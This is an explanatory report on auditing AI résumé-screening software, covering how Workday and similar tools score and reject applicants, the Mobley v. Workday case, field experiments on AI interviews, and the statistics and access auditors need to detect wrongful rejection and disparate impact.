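# Auditing AI Recruitment Software at Scale: Efficiency, Accountability and the Evidence Auditors Need

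## How automated screening works and how many applications it handles

Screening software scores, ranks, filters or rejects job applications before a person reads them, or without anyone reading them. Employers generally buy it from a vendor, the company that builds and hosts it. It often comes as features inside an applicant tracking system, the database an employer uses to collect applications and move them through the stages of hiring. The employer chooses which features to switch on, sets the job requirements and decides whom to hire.

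Employers want screening software because they receive enormous numbers of applications. The worry is that it rejects suitable people, or rejects more people of one race, sex or age than another, without anyone noticing. Burrows (2026) warns in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that without guardrails the software can reject qualified people for reasons that nobody, not even the employer, can properly explain. She used to chair the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law.

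Workday, an American vendor, offers the best view of how automated screening works in practice. It publishes its administrator guides, and court filings in *Mobley v. Workday*, a discrimination lawsuit brought by job seekers, contain details that vendors do not usually make public.

### One application, from upload to rejection

Suppose someone applies for a shop job with an employer that uses Workday Recruiting, an applicant tracking system. She uploads a résumé and fills in a short questionnaire.

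The first step is parsing, which turns the résumé into data that the software can compare. According to Workday's notes on the feature, a machine-learning system looks for skills throughout the document, including in job descriptions, degrees, certificates, honours and publications, as well as any section headed "Skills". It matches these skills to a catalogue called Skills Cloud, which Workday assembled from public and purchased data sets.

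Her questionnaire answers go through a cruder test. Many systems let employers set knock-out questions, where one wrong answer ends the application. SAP's *Creating Rejection Screening Questions*, a lesson for users of its SmartRecruiters system, gives the example "Do you want to work in an office location?" The system can automatically reject an applicant who answers no. Employers can also attach points to answers. In Workday's *Assign Scores to Questionnaire Responses*, a training video from 2026, an applicant who is legally eligible to work gets 100 points and one who is not gets zero. Applicants who offer more weekly hours also score higher, so someone who can work only part-time ranks lower but isn't rejected.

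Workday's own mechanism for automatic decisions is called automatic stage routing. Workday's *Steps: Automatically Advance or Decline Candidates* (2024) explains that the employer writes condition rules based on the application, the questionnaire or the job details. The system checks the rules in order, carries out the action attached to the first rule the applicant meets, and ignores the rest. An applicant who meets both an "advance" rule and a "decline" rule therefore gets whichever the employer listed first.

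If an applicant passes the rules and the employer has switched the feature on, Candidate Skills Match compares the skills in the application with those in the job posting. It gives extra weight to skills that the posting marks as required. It then labels the application "strong", "good", "fair" or "low", or marks it "pending" or "unable to score". A background process updates the labels every hour.

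The June 2023 version of Workday's *Concept: Candidate Skills Match* lists cases in which the software cannot calculate a score and shows either "Low" or "Unable to Score". These include an application or posting in a language other than English, too little skills data, and an unsupported file format. A "Low" can therefore mean either that the applicant is a poor match or that the software could not calculate a score. The calculation also leaves out how recently the applicant acquired a skill, how long she used it and how many years she has worked in total, all of which a human reader would normally consider.

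The recruiter then sees a list of applicants with the label beside each name. Depending on the settings, the recruiter can click the label to see the matched and missing skills. In another training video, Workday's *Review the Responses to a Questionnaire*, the list also has a column for the total questionnaire score. The recruiter opens one applicant's profile and moves her to the next stage from there.

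In a 2025 court brief, Workday described several ways its customers reject applicants. Some review every application and reject people one at a time, some sort applicants into groups and send mass rejection emails, and some look only at people recommended by someone they know. An employer can also have the system send a rejection as soon as an applicant meets a condition, such as being unwilling to relocate. The plaintiffs point to rejections that arrived very quickly or outside business hours as signs of automated screening. Workday responds that an employer's own settings can produce such emails without AI. Each explanation could be true of some emails, and applicants cannot tell which applies to theirs.

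### Filters, trained models and language models

It helps to separate the kinds of software that can stand behind a rejection, because they go wrong differently.

An employer-set filter applies a rule the employer wrote, so anyone who can see the rule can tell whether it makes sense. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), issued in the Workday case, treats such filters separately. The court reasoned that where the employer alone picked the criteria, Workday's software is no different from a spreadsheet the employer sorts itself, and Workday would not be liable for the result as the employer's agent.

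A trained scoring model learns its criteria from examples. Dayforce's *How Candidate Grades Are Determined* (2025) describes one that grades outside applicants by keyword match and years of experience, then adjusts its scoring to the employer's past choices. Applicants whom recruiters moved forward count as positive examples, and those they declined before an interview count as negative ones. This learning typically starts once a job has 20 of each. Employers cannot change the factors, which Dayforce presents as a safeguard for consistency. Dayforce also removes names before grading. That should make the grades fairer, but if recruiters rejected applicants unfairly, the model still has those rejections to learn from.

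Candidate Skills Match doesn't fit either description neatly. It uses machine learning, but Workday's guide describes only comparing an application with a posting, not learning from past hires. The plaintiffs allege that Workday trains its AI on employers' existing workforces, which Workday denies.

The newest kind of screening uses a large language model, the technology behind chatbots. In August 2026 Workday (2026) announced an optional update to Spotlight, a grading feature in its HiredScore product. With the update, a language model checks the résumé against each qualification in the posting and writes a short explanation that points to the relevant passages. Applicants who meet every basic qualification get an A or a B, and the others get a C or a D. A good applicant will therefore get a C or a D if the model wrongly marks even one basic qualification as not met. The explanation should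 make such a mistake easy to catch if someone opens the applicant's profile.

### When a low rank amounts to a rejection

Workday insists that its AI does not reject anyone. It told the court that every application remains available for a person to review and that customers can ignore the labels.

Suppose a posting draws 500 applications. The recruiter sorts them by score, reads the top 40, finds enough people to interview and rejects the other 460 with one bulk email. The recruiter, not an automated rule, rejected those 460 people, but nobody read their applications because the score determined which ones got read.

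The District Court similarly read the plaintiffs' claim as being that Workday's AI takes part in the hiring decision, which is broader than a claim of automatic rejection. An applicant labeled "low" could therefore count as having been denied a recommendation. The court left open whether anything below "strong" should count too. It was ruling at an early stage on whether applicants could receive notice of the case, and it made no finding that the software discriminates.

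How much a low rank hurts an applicant depends on how far down the list recruiters read, which a product manual cannot show. The ranking is a minor convenience for an employer who reads every application, but it comes close to deciding who is considered when recruiters stop after the first 40.

### How many applications

The most quoted number in the case, 1.1 billion, is safer to use as a count of applications received than of applications rejected. The court order repeats Workday's statement that "1.1 billion applications were rejected using Workday" since September 2020. In the brief, Workday's lawyers derived that number from the plaintiffs' figures for 2023, which were 266 million applications and 24 million job offers. Subtracting the offers and multiplying by about four and a half years does give 1.1 billion. But the sworn declaration they cite alongside it gives more than 1.1 billion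 as the number of applications received between 2020 and 2024. The number of rejections must be lower, because some applicants got offers, withdrew or were still waiting. Workday also had a reason to prefer a big number, since it was arguing that the group of possible plaintiffs was too large to notify.

BIN 1340's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) gives a better figure for 2024. The plaintiffs count more than 356 million applications and more than 27 million offers, numbers they attribute to a Workday witness. That is about 13 applications per offer, up from 11 the year before, because applications rose by a third while offers rose by an eighth. Part of the reason may be that applicants also use automation. SHRM's *Recruitment Is Broken* describes employers "inundated" by people who use AI tools to apply for jobs in bulk. New Workday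 customers would also raise the totals, but would not by themselves explain the increase in applications per offer.

These figures count applications that passed through Workday's database, and its AI did not score all of them. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises filings from November 2026 in which Workday reviewed the employers named in the plaintiffs' declarations. Workday counted 112 that had enabled one of the AI features at issue and nearly 500 that had not. Those employers are not a random sample, and the count comes from the defendant, but it is still a good reason not to treat 356 million applications as 356 million AI decisions.

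Outside Workday, there are only surveys, and their figures differ widely. SHRM, the American association for human-resources staff, polled 1,908 of them in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026*. Of these, 39% worked in organisations that use AI somewhere in human resources, and 27% in organisations that use it for recruiting, which includes scheduling interviews and placing advertisements. Among the largest organisations, 60% used AI in human resources. Hiring managers give much higher figures. *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI* (Bramwell, 2026) reports a poll of 1,000 US managers for the résumé site Resume Genius, in which 79% said that their companies use AI in hiring and 35% said that they use it to screen or rank applications. In July, *87% of Employers Use AI to Hire* (O'Bannon, 2026) cited a later Resume Genius report that put overall use at 87%, with screening the most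 common purpose.

Two polls disagree sharply on how many employers reject applicants without a person looking at them. In the Resume Genius poll reported by Bramwell, 6% of managers said that AI can advance or reject applicants with limited human review, and another 19% said that it screens out some applicants under rules that people set, for a total of 25%. MyPerfectResume's *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut* reports a March 2026 poll with the same number of respondents, run through the same polling company. In that poll, 65% said that AI automatically rejects applicants before a person sees them, and 14% said that it rejects more than half.

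Wording probably accounts for much of the gap between the two figures. A manager whose system turns away people without a work permit might well agree that "AI" rejects applicants, even though the system is only applying a simple rule. Both companies also sell help to job seekers who fear the software, which if anything makes the lower figure more believable. A third survey, of nearly 1,400 workers, does not settle which figure is right. HR Dive reports that among companies using AI, 35% reject people on its recommendation at any stage and 39% do so only at the initial stages, but these rejections may or may not involve a person reading the application. The polls don't support an estimate much more precise than between a quarter and two-thirds of employers.

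### Is reading them all impractical?

The usual defence of screening software is that nobody could possibly read everything. This is partly a matter of arithmetic.

Reading 356 million applications at one minute each would take about 5.9 million hours, or some 2,850 full-time working years of 2,080 hours. That work would be divided among the more than 11,500 organisations that use Workday's software, by the company's count in the filings that Bot Mutiny summarises. Spread evenly, it comes to about 520 hours a year for each organisation, or ten hours a week.

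The average makes reading every application look easier than it is, because not all of those organisations use the recruiting product and the ones that do have more to read. Large employers receive far more. *Help Wanted, Screened by Algorithms*, an article from the University of Miami Law Review, reports that Google received over 3 million applications in 2024 and the consultancy McKinsey about 1 million. At one minute each, Google's applications would take 50,000 hours to read, or 24 people working full time for a year. In one minute, a reader could notice a missing licence but could hardly weigh up an unusual career. At five minutes each, the average organisation would need more than one full-time reader and Google would need about 120.

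At 13 applications per offer, skimming each application for one minute takes 13 minutes per offer, and reading each for five minutes takes a little over an hour. That does not seem a long time to spend choosing an employee. But if a single posting draws 1,000 applicants, even the skim takes nearly 17 hours. Reading every application is therefore impractical for some employers and some postings. For many others it is feasible but expensive, and whether it is worth the expense depends on what the readers would catch.

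### Measuring differences between groups

An audit might catch discrimination. In US law, a practice has a disparate impact if it is neutral on its face but disadvantages a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. Plaintiffs must identify the specific practice and show that it caused a significant disparity. In race and sex cases, the employer can respond that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The plaintiffs can still win if they show that the employer refused to adopt a less harmful alternative that would have served it equally well.

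The disparity between groups is simple to calculate. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who pass a given step. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Suppose 600 people under 40 and 400 people aged 40 or over apply for a job, and the software passes 180 of the younger applicants and 84 of the older ones. The selection rates are 30% and 21%, and the impact ratio for older applicants is 21 ÷ 30, or 0.70.

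Under the four-fifths rule, which is an American rule of thumb and not the legal test, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of disparate impact. In the example, 12 more older applicants would have had to pass for the ratio to reach 0.8. The ratio also depends on what counts as passing. With labels like Workday's, it could be above 0.8 if "fair" counts as a pass but below 0.8 if only "strong" does.

The rule of thumb comes from the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC now intends to rescind. In *The Big Ten*, the law firm Constangy interprets the plan as an attack on the disparate-impact theory itself. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review, and the law firm Ogletree Deakins noted that the agency's agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January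 2027. Rescission would remove the rule's official source, but only Congress can repeal the disparate-impact provisions of the Civil Rights Act.

However, impact ratios can miss wrongful rejection, which is the rejection of an applicant whom a careful reader, using the employer's own criteria, would have advanced. Software that rejected applications at random would score close to 1.0 for every large group, but it would reject excellent applicants along with hopeless ones. In the MyPerfectResume poll, 47% of respondents said that AI may have filtered out people they would have moved forward. They can't know unless somebody reads the rejected applications. What do applicants and employers lose when nobody does, and what could replace reading them all?

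## What automated screening saves employers: field experiments and company data

The best evidence for automation comes from field experiments, in which researchers randomly assign real applicants to different hiring procedures and compare the results. Two recent experiments tested AI that interviews applicants, which goes further than scoring or filtering résumés but addresses the same problem of too many applicants for too few recruiters. For résumé scoring, the most useful study is a simulation on one company's old records. Together these studies provide fairly good evidence that software can help employers choose better people, but they provide much less information about the people it turns away.

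### Does the software pick better people?

For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment firm that finds call-centre staff in the Philippines for large American and European companies. Between March and June 2025, the firm received 70,884 applications and judged 67,056 of them eligible. It randomly assigned 40,103 applicants to be interviewed by an AI voice agent and 13,557 by a human recruiter, and let the rest choose between the two. The AI and the recruiters followed the same interview guide. Applicants then took a language and reasoning test, and a human recruiter always made the final decision.

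In the human group, 8.70% of applicants received an offer, 5.63% started work and 4.62% were still there a month later. In the AI group, the figures were 9.73%, 6.62% and 5.42%, so about eight more applicants per thousand were still in the job after a month.

Recruiters gave higher scores to interviews they hadn't conducted themselves, but they don't seem to have lowered the bar for hiring. If they had, more of the new hires should have left early. Instead, 60% of those who accepted an offer in the AI group were still employed after a month, against 57% in the human group. The difference is small, and only borderline significant once the analysis accounts for similarities among decisions by the same recruiter. Jabarian and Henkel (2026), in a revision of *Voice AI in Firms*, add that the new hires were no less productive.

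The transcripts suggest why. The AI covered 6.8 topics per interview on average and the humans 5.5. Human recruiters also broke off about a quarter of their interviews because the applicant seemed not to meet some requirement, while the AI did so in about 7%. Part of the gain may come simply from hearing people out. The firm's own recruiters had not seen it coming: 36% of those surveyed predicted fewer offers after AI interviews and only 15% predicted more. (After the study, Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the firm.)

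*Better Together* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments at micro1, a recruitment platform whose AI interviews applicants for 30 to 40 minutes and rates their skills. Two of the paper's authors are affiliated with micro1. One experiment involved 1,108 applicants for four technical jobs, all of whom had completed the AI interview. Some recruiters saw the AI's ratings, while others saw only the résumé and a keyword-match score. Hiring managers then interviewed the 140 finalists without knowing which recruiters had seen the ratings. They passed 46% of the finalists chosen with the ratings and 29% of the rest. With so few finalists, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 34 percentage points.

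The other experiment was closer to ordinary hiring. An advertisement for a junior software engineer drew 34,493 applicants. The platform invited 25,536 of them to an AI interview and handled the other 8,957 conventionally, and recruiters picked 35 finalists from each group. Nineteen finalists from the AI group passed the final interview, compared with 12 from the conventional group. The gain of 20 percentage points is therefore a difference of seven people, and shuffling the group labels at random produces a gap that large about 15% of the time. The AI group was also nearly three times as big, so its best 35 applicants should be better even if the AI interview had no effect. Aka and colleagues estimate that this could account for up to 4.5 of the 20 points.

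Neither experiment at micro1 followed candidates after they were hired. Passing an interview with a hiring manager is a reasonable sign of quality, but it does not measure performance on the job.

### Whose time does it save?

The AI did not speed up hiring in the Philippines. Among people who applied remotely and later started work, it reached the typical applicant sooner, after about 8 hours instead of 12. But recruiters then took a median of 6.7 days to decide, compared with 2.6 days after interviews they conducted themselves. The median time from application to first day at work was 22 days with the AI and 19 without it.

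Whether AI interviews saved money depends on wages. Jabarian and Henkel estimate that a human interview costs $2.48 where wages are low and $6.37 where they are high. They estimate that an AI interview costs $1.30 to $3.03, depending on the vendor's price, on top of $10,000 to set up the system. In a high-wage country, the AI pays for itself within 3,000 interviews at any of those prices. In the Philippines, it takes 8,475 interviews at the lowest price and never pays for itself at the highest. These are rough estimates, not figures from the firm's accounts, and they cover only the interview, which a recruiter still has to review.

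The saving in recruiters' time at micro1 is an estimate, because nobody timed the work. Aka and colleagues assume that recruiters go through applications 200 at a time until they have filled 35 interview slots. On that assumption, the AI cuts their work from about 160 hours to 82, which is worth about $4,300 at $55 an hour. The applicants spent about 4,170 hours being interviewed, or 53 hours for every hour the recruiters saved. A vendor's claim about time saved may rest on a similar calculation and may leave out the applicants' hours.

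Three-quarters of the applicants invited to the interview never completed it. Recruiters could still shortlist them but ignored them, so for 19,133 people, skipping the interview amounted to a rejection. The process probably lost strong applicants as well as weak ones, because Aka and colleagues found that, among people with similar résumés, those likely to pass the interview were about as likely to drop out as anyone else. Women dropped out slightly more often than men.

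In a newer and more worrying experiment, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned over 3,000 job applicants to different kinds of interview or to none. According to Aka and colleagues' summary, requiring applicants for US technology jobs to record answers for an AI to assess cut the number who continued by about 53%, and the best-qualified applicants and women were the most likely to be put off. An employer using this kind of screening could save a lot of reading but lose some of its strongest applicants.

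Applicants in the Philippines were much more willing. Only 5% broke off the interview because they did not want to talk to an AI, and 78% of those offered a choice chose the AI. However, a 10-to-20-minute call about an entry-level job is less demanding than a 40-minute technical examination. Even in this group, those who chose a human interviewer had somewhat higher test scores.

### Why wrongful rejections don't show up

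A recruiter who reads only the top 40 of 500 applications will learn how those 40 do at interview and, later, how her hires do at work, but she will never learn how any of the other 460 would have done.

Employers see how applicants perform only if they advance them, which is known as the selective-labels problem. Let Y = 1 if an applicant would succeed given the chance, and let I = 1 if she gets the chance. The employer can calculate P(Y = 1 | I = 1), the share of good applicants among those it advanced, but not P(Y = 1 | I = 0), the share among those it rejected. Yet the savings come from the rejected group. Each application that nobody reads saves the same minute or more of reading time whether or not the applicant would have succeeded.

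A higher pass rate among finalists does not show that an employer missed fewer suitable applicants. Suppose two employers each pick 35 finalists and 19 pass. If the first had 40 suitable applicants and the second had 2,000, the first missed 21 suitable people and the second missed 1,981. With only 35 slots, the second employer had to turn most of them away, and it has little reason to care which ones. But the applicants have reason to care, and so does a court if the people missed come disproportionately from one group.

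The software can also have this problem. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) describes a common way of training hiring models that counts everyone the recruiters did not interview as someone the firm would not have hired. Like Dayforce's grading model, a model trained this way treats past rejections as correct.

Aka and colleagues did at least follow up on some of the people who were turned away, checking 3,641 applicants' LinkedIn profiles after five months. Of the shortlisted applicants, 41% reported a new job, compared with 21% of those who had failed the AI interview and 16% of those who had never completed it. These figures help show who was seriously looking for work, but not whether the applicants who didn't get the job would have been good at it.

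The experiment in the Philippines is less affected by the problem because the firm did little screening beforehand and tried to interview nearly everyone. The strongest experimental result in favour of automation therefore comes from an employer that used AI to interview more people, and it is weak evidence for software that rejects applicants without an interview.

### Estimating what rejected applicants would have done

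Li and colleagues address the selective-labels problem directly. They obtained 88,666 applications for jobs in business and data analysis at a Fortune 500 company, dated from January 2016 to April 2019. The company's recruiters had rejected 95% of applicants on the résumé alone, and only about one in ten of those they interviewed took a job there. The researchers trained two models on the earlier applications and then examined which applicants each would have selected for an interview from 2018 onwards.

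The standard model ranks applicants by their predicted chance of being hired if interviewed. The exploring model adds a bonus for unfamiliarity:

score = predicted chance of being hired + 1.96 × uncertainty

The uncertainty term grows as an applicant's background differs more from those in the training data. If two applicants have the same predicted chance, the exploring model ranks the one with the less familiar background higher, because interviewing her provides more new information. The term shrinks as the model is trained on more applicants like her.

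Both models would have picked people the recruiters rejected, and those people have no interview results. Li and colleagues try three ways of dealing with this.

The simplest approach is to look only at people who were interviewed. Among them, applicants whom the models scored highly were much more likely to get the job. Applicants of the kind recruiters most wanted to interview were no more likely to get it, and perhaps slightly less likely. But this comparison could be unfair to the recruiters, who might have been very good at rejecting unsuitable applicants before the interviews.

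So the researchers also estimate results for the full set of applicants by reweighting. Suppose 100 applicants have similar backgrounds, recruiters interviewed 10 of them, and 3 of the 10 got the job. Each interviewed applicant stands for ten, so the estimate is that 30 of the 100 would have got the job if interviewed. In general, an interviewed applicant counts 1/p times, where p is the probability that recruiters would interview someone with her recorded characteristics. This works only if the 10 were not better than the other 90 in ways missing from the data. That is fairly plausible here, since recruiters never met the applicants before choosing whom to interview and saw little beyond what the researchers had. Reweighting can't provide estimates for kinds of applicant whom nobody interviewed.

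The reweighted estimates, with the make-up of each group of interviewees, are:

| Who chooses the interviewees | Share of interviewees hired | Share of interviewees who are Black or Hispanic |
|---|---|---|
| Human recruiters | 10% | 9.4% |
| Standard model | 32% | 4.2% |
| Exploring model | 27% | 24.3% |

The remaining method relies on the company's random assignment of applicants to résumé screeners, some of whom were far more lenient than others. A screener at the 75th percentile of leniency passed 50% more applicants than one at the 25th. A lenient screener's interviewees therefore include people whom a strict colleague would have rejected, and their results show what the strict colleague missed. If strict screeners were good at judging talent, their picks should have done better than those of lenient screeners, but they did not. Among these borderline applicants, those with high scores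 from the exploring model were more likely to get the job. This is about as close as old records can come to showing how rejected applicants would have done, but it covers only borderline cases, not people whom every screener would have turned down.

The table implies that either model would have spared employers many fruitless interviews. About 13% of applicants were Black or Hispanic. Their selection rate was roughly 0.69 times that of other applicants under the recruiters, but only 0.29 times under the standard model. The model with the highest hiring rate is also the one that would most clearly fail the four-fifths rule.

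The exploring model would fail it too, in the other direction, because everyone else's selection rate would be about 0.47 times the rate for Black and Hispanic applicants. Li and colleagues present the model as a way to improve both quality and diversity, and by their measures it does. It also sets no quotas, and a version without access to race, ethnicity or gender still selected more Black, Hispanic and female applicants than the recruiters did. But an employer that adopted the model would need to explain the gap in selection rates after a bias audit.

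Reweighting also cannot fix the measure of quality, which is mostly whether the company made an offer and the applicant accepted it. If the company's interviewers were biased, the models learned to pick the applicants those interviewers preferred. Li and colleagues had performance ratings and promotions for only a small number of hires, and these data weakly supported the models.

### When applying gets cheaper too

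Applicants automate too. As they send more applications, employers rely more on software, which makes each application less likely to succeed and gives applicants a reason to send even more. Employers and applicants could all end up worse off, even though they are acting sensibly.

The extra applications may also be less informative. Employers used to learn something from a carefully tailored cover letter, because people who were serious about a job and suited to it were more willing to put in the effort of writing one. Economists call this a costly signal. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied what happened to this signal on Freelancer.com, where clients hire freelancers for one-off jobs, in this case coding. They used a language model to measure how closely each proposal fitted the job advertised. Before language models became common, a proposal that was one standard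 deviation better tailored improved a freelancer's chances of being hired as much as cutting her price by $26, on jobs where bids ran from $30 to $250. Clients had good reason to value tailoring, because it predicted whether the freelancer would finish the job.

Afterwards, tailoring stopped predicting that, and clients became much less willing to pay for tailored proposals. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, the better-tailored ones had taken less effort.

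To estimate the effect on hiring, Galdin and Silbert simulated the earlier market with the signal removed entirely. Clients hired the most able fifth of freelancers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Wages fell by 5%, which made up for the weaker hires, so clients were hardly worse off and freelancers bore the loss. These numbers come from a model of one market for small jobs, whereas a company choosing a permanent employee has other information, such as interviews.

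Some of the work that screening software saves employers may exist only because AI helps people send more applications. None of these studies measures how many applications AI adds, but a rough limit is possible. On Workday's system, applications per offer rose from about 11 in 2023 to 13 in 2024. Even if AI caused the entire increase, that would be about one application in six. Applications were also increasing long before chatbots. According to an industry study that Li and colleagues cite, the average corporate opening drew 100 applications in 2010 and 200 in 2020. So employers would probably have faced most of the reading that software saved them in 2024 even if applicants had not used AI. Some applicants were already using AI tools in 2023, however, so the comparison may understate AI's effect, and those tools have improved a lot since 2024, so the conclusion may no longer hold.

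Besides handling more applications, employers now have to work harder to find out who can do the job. In the larger experiment at micro1, more than 35 applicants in each group had a perfect keyword score, so the score alone could not have picked 35 finalists. Of those who completed the AI interview, 21% showed no familiarity with a required skill they had listed on their résumé. People exaggerated on résumés long before ChatGPT, so AI is not the only cause. Still, one effect of a 40-minute AI interview is to make applicants put in the kind of effort that used to make applications informative.

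### Compared with human readers

Defenders of screening software reasonably argue that it should not be compared with a careful, fair-minded reader who has plenty of time. In one study that Li and colleagues cite, recruiters hiring software engineers spent a median of 31 seconds on each résumé. Li and colleagues' own data include both generous and strict screeners, so an applicant's chances can depend heavily on who reads her résumé.

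People also discriminate when hiring. The standard U.S. benchmark is *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), by Kline, Rose and Walters. They sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications to jobs at 108 of the country's largest employers and randomly varied the applicants' names and other characteristics. Employers were 2.1 percentage points less likely to contact applicants with distinctively Black names than those with distinctively white names.

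The gaps varied widely between companies. The racial gap had a standard deviation of 1.9 points across employers, so a company one standard deviation below the average had almost no gap, while one the same distance above it had a gap of about 4 points. The average gap between men and women was not statistically significant, but its standard deviation was 2.7 points because some companies favoured men and others favoured women. J-PAL's *Characterizing Firm-Level Discrimination in the United States*, a summary of the experiment, reports no significant gap for applicants who listed an LGBTQ+ club or gender-neutral pronouns.

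This is strong evidence against assuming that traditional hiring is fair, but weaker evidence about human readers, because Kline and colleagues recorded whether an employer got in touch. Large employers were already using software to filter applications, so some of the gap could come from filters. Evidence that hiring in general is biased also does not show that a given piece of software is less biased. In Li and colleagues' simulation, the standard model produced worse outcomes for Black and Hispanic applicants than the recruiters had.

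There is some direct evidence that AI can reduce discrimination, at least as applicants perceive it. In a survey after the interviews in the Philippines, 3.3% of applicants in the AI group reported gender discrimination, compared with 6.0% in the human group. However, only 14% of those invited completed the survey, and applicants can't see how recruiters later weigh their interview answers.

Defenders of automated screening have a stronger argument when they say that human screening is hard to audit. A recruiter rarely records why she skipped a résumé, and she might notice if someone handed her the same one twice under different names. Kline and colleagues needed an average of about 770 fictitious applications per employer to measure gaps of a few percentage points. With software, an auditor could run the same application repeatedly, changing one detail at a time, if the vendor or employer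 gave her access.

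## What an auditor must see: sample sizes and kinds of access

An auditor needs to read only a small random sample of rejected applications to estimate how often screening software rejects people it shouldn't. To learn why the software scored people as it did, or whether the vendor knew about a problem, she would have to run the software herself, look inside it or read internal documents, and vendors have reasons to refuse that access.

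### How many applications to read

Suppose software has rejected a million applications. The auditor picks 1,000 of them at random, reads each one against the employer's own criteria and finds ten people who should have advanced. She estimates that 1% of the rejections were wrongful. The usual margin of error, at 95% confidence, is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

where p is the share she found and n is the number of applications she read. Here it comes to 0.6 percentage points, so the true rate probably lies between 0.4% and 1.6%. (The formula is slightly off for events this rare. An exact calculation gives 0.5% to 1.8%.) The software has therefore wrongly rejected something like 10,000 people, although the auditor can name only ten of them.

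The size of the pool is not in the formula because it hardly matters. If the software had rejected 10,000 applications instead of a million, the same sample would give a margin of 0.59 points instead of 0.62. The size of the sample matters much more, but the auditor would have to read four times as many applications to halve the margin.

Reading 1,000 applications at five minutes each takes about 83 hours, or two weeks of one person's time. A large employer can therefore estimate how many good applicants it rejects, even if it can't read every application.

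The main weakness of the audit is the reader's own mistakes. If 1% of rejections are wrongful and she also objects by mistake to 2% of the sound ones, she will report a rate of about 3%, however many applications she reads. It would help to have two people read each application independently, to mix in some that the software advanced, and to hide the software's decision from both readers. The rejections also have to be sampled from everyone who was turned away, including people ranked so low that no recruiter opened their applications.

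Comparing groups takes more data. Suppose the software passes 10% of one group and 8% of another, an impact ratio of 0.8. The auditor wants a test that raises a false alarm only 5% of the time when there is no gap (its significance level) and catches a gap of this size 80% of the time (its power). The number of applicants she needs in each group is

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

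where p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates and p̄ is their average. The answer is about 3,200. It depends heavily on how strict the software is, even when the impact ratio stays the same:

| Selection rates | Impact ratio | Applicants needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 40% | 0.8 | 390 |
| 10% and 8% | 0.8 | 3,200 |
| 1% and 0.8% | 0.8 | 35,000 |

A computer can count the applicants who passed, so the applications don't have to be read. Someone still has to give the auditor the records, and testing software that rejects nearly everyone requires the most records.

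### When the numbers are too small or too large

Take the earlier example of 600 applicants under 40, of whom 30% passed, and 400 older applicants, of whom 21% passed. A standard check, which Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, also use, is

z = (p₁ − p₂) ÷ √(p̂(1 − p̂)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

where p̂ is the selection rate for both groups together and n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups. A z of 1.96 or more counts as statistically significant, and in this case it is 3.2. Now suppose a smaller employer passes 18 of 60 younger applicants and 8 of 40 older ones. The impact ratio is slightly worse, at 0.67, but z is only 1.1, so the gap could easily be luck.

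A group can be too small to provide conclusive evidence however large the gap, as *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) points out. If software passes 10% of applicants overall and rejects all 28 members of some group, the result still falls just short of significance at the 5% level, because the chance of 28 rejections in a row is 0.9²⁸, or 5.2%. This is a particular problem for people who belong to several groups at once, such as Black women over 50. One approach, which *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) traces to Kearns and colleagues, is to relax the fairness requirement for smaller groups. This makes the requirement testable, but it gives the smallest groups the least protection.

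Auditors can get larger samples by combining data from many jobs or employers, but this can also hide gaps between groups. For example, a vendor that recommended only men for jobs as doctors and only women for jobs as nurses could have equal overall selection rates for men and women. Bommasani and colleagues studied pymetrics, a vendor whose software scored people on how they played a set of online games. They obtained 4.2 million applications that 3.4 million people made to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Overall, the software recommended 58.3% of applications from white people and 52.5% of those from Black people, a ratio of 0.90. But when the researchers tested positions separately, they found a ratio below 0.8 and a statistically significant gap against Black applicants at 82 of the 772 positions they could test. Those 82 positions received 26% of all applications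 from Black people.

When auditors test hundreds of positions, some will fail by chance. The researchers initially found 136 failing positions. That fell to 82 after they applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which aims to keep false alarms to about 5% of the positions flagged. They probably missed others, since more than half of the 1,746 positions had too little data to test for Black applicants, partly because only 40% of all applicants had reported their race.

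With very large samples, by contrast, almost any gap is statistically significant. If software passes 50.0% of a million men and 49.8% of a million women, z is 2.8, although the impact ratio is 0.996 and hardly anyone would call the gap unfair. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (Chien, Zink and Chen, 2025) reviews 15 US enforcement actions and notes that courts generally also want practical significance, meaning a gap big enough to matter.

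A pass or fail close to the threshold deserves little trust. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) audited the same models repeatedly, changing only the numerical settings of the computation. Of the 17 pass-fail verdicts where the margin of error included the threshold, 6 changed, while none of the other 43 did. An auditor who finds an impact ratio of 0.81 should therefore report the margin of error, which may matter more than which side of 0.8 the figure falls on.

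### What each kind of access can show

So far the auditor has needed only outcome data, the records of who applied, how the software scored them and what happened to them. Other kinds of access answer other questions:

| What the auditor gets | What she can find out | What she still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome data | Whether groups pass at different rates | Whether the software is the cause |
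| Black-box access | Whether changing one detail changes the result | How many real applicants this affects |
| Partial internal access, such as probabilities | Whether scores differ in ways that a pass or fail conceals | Why they differ |
| White-box access | How the model arrives at a score | Whether anyone knew of a problem |
| Documents and training data | What the vendor knew and which alternatives it considered | Whether the software behaves as described |

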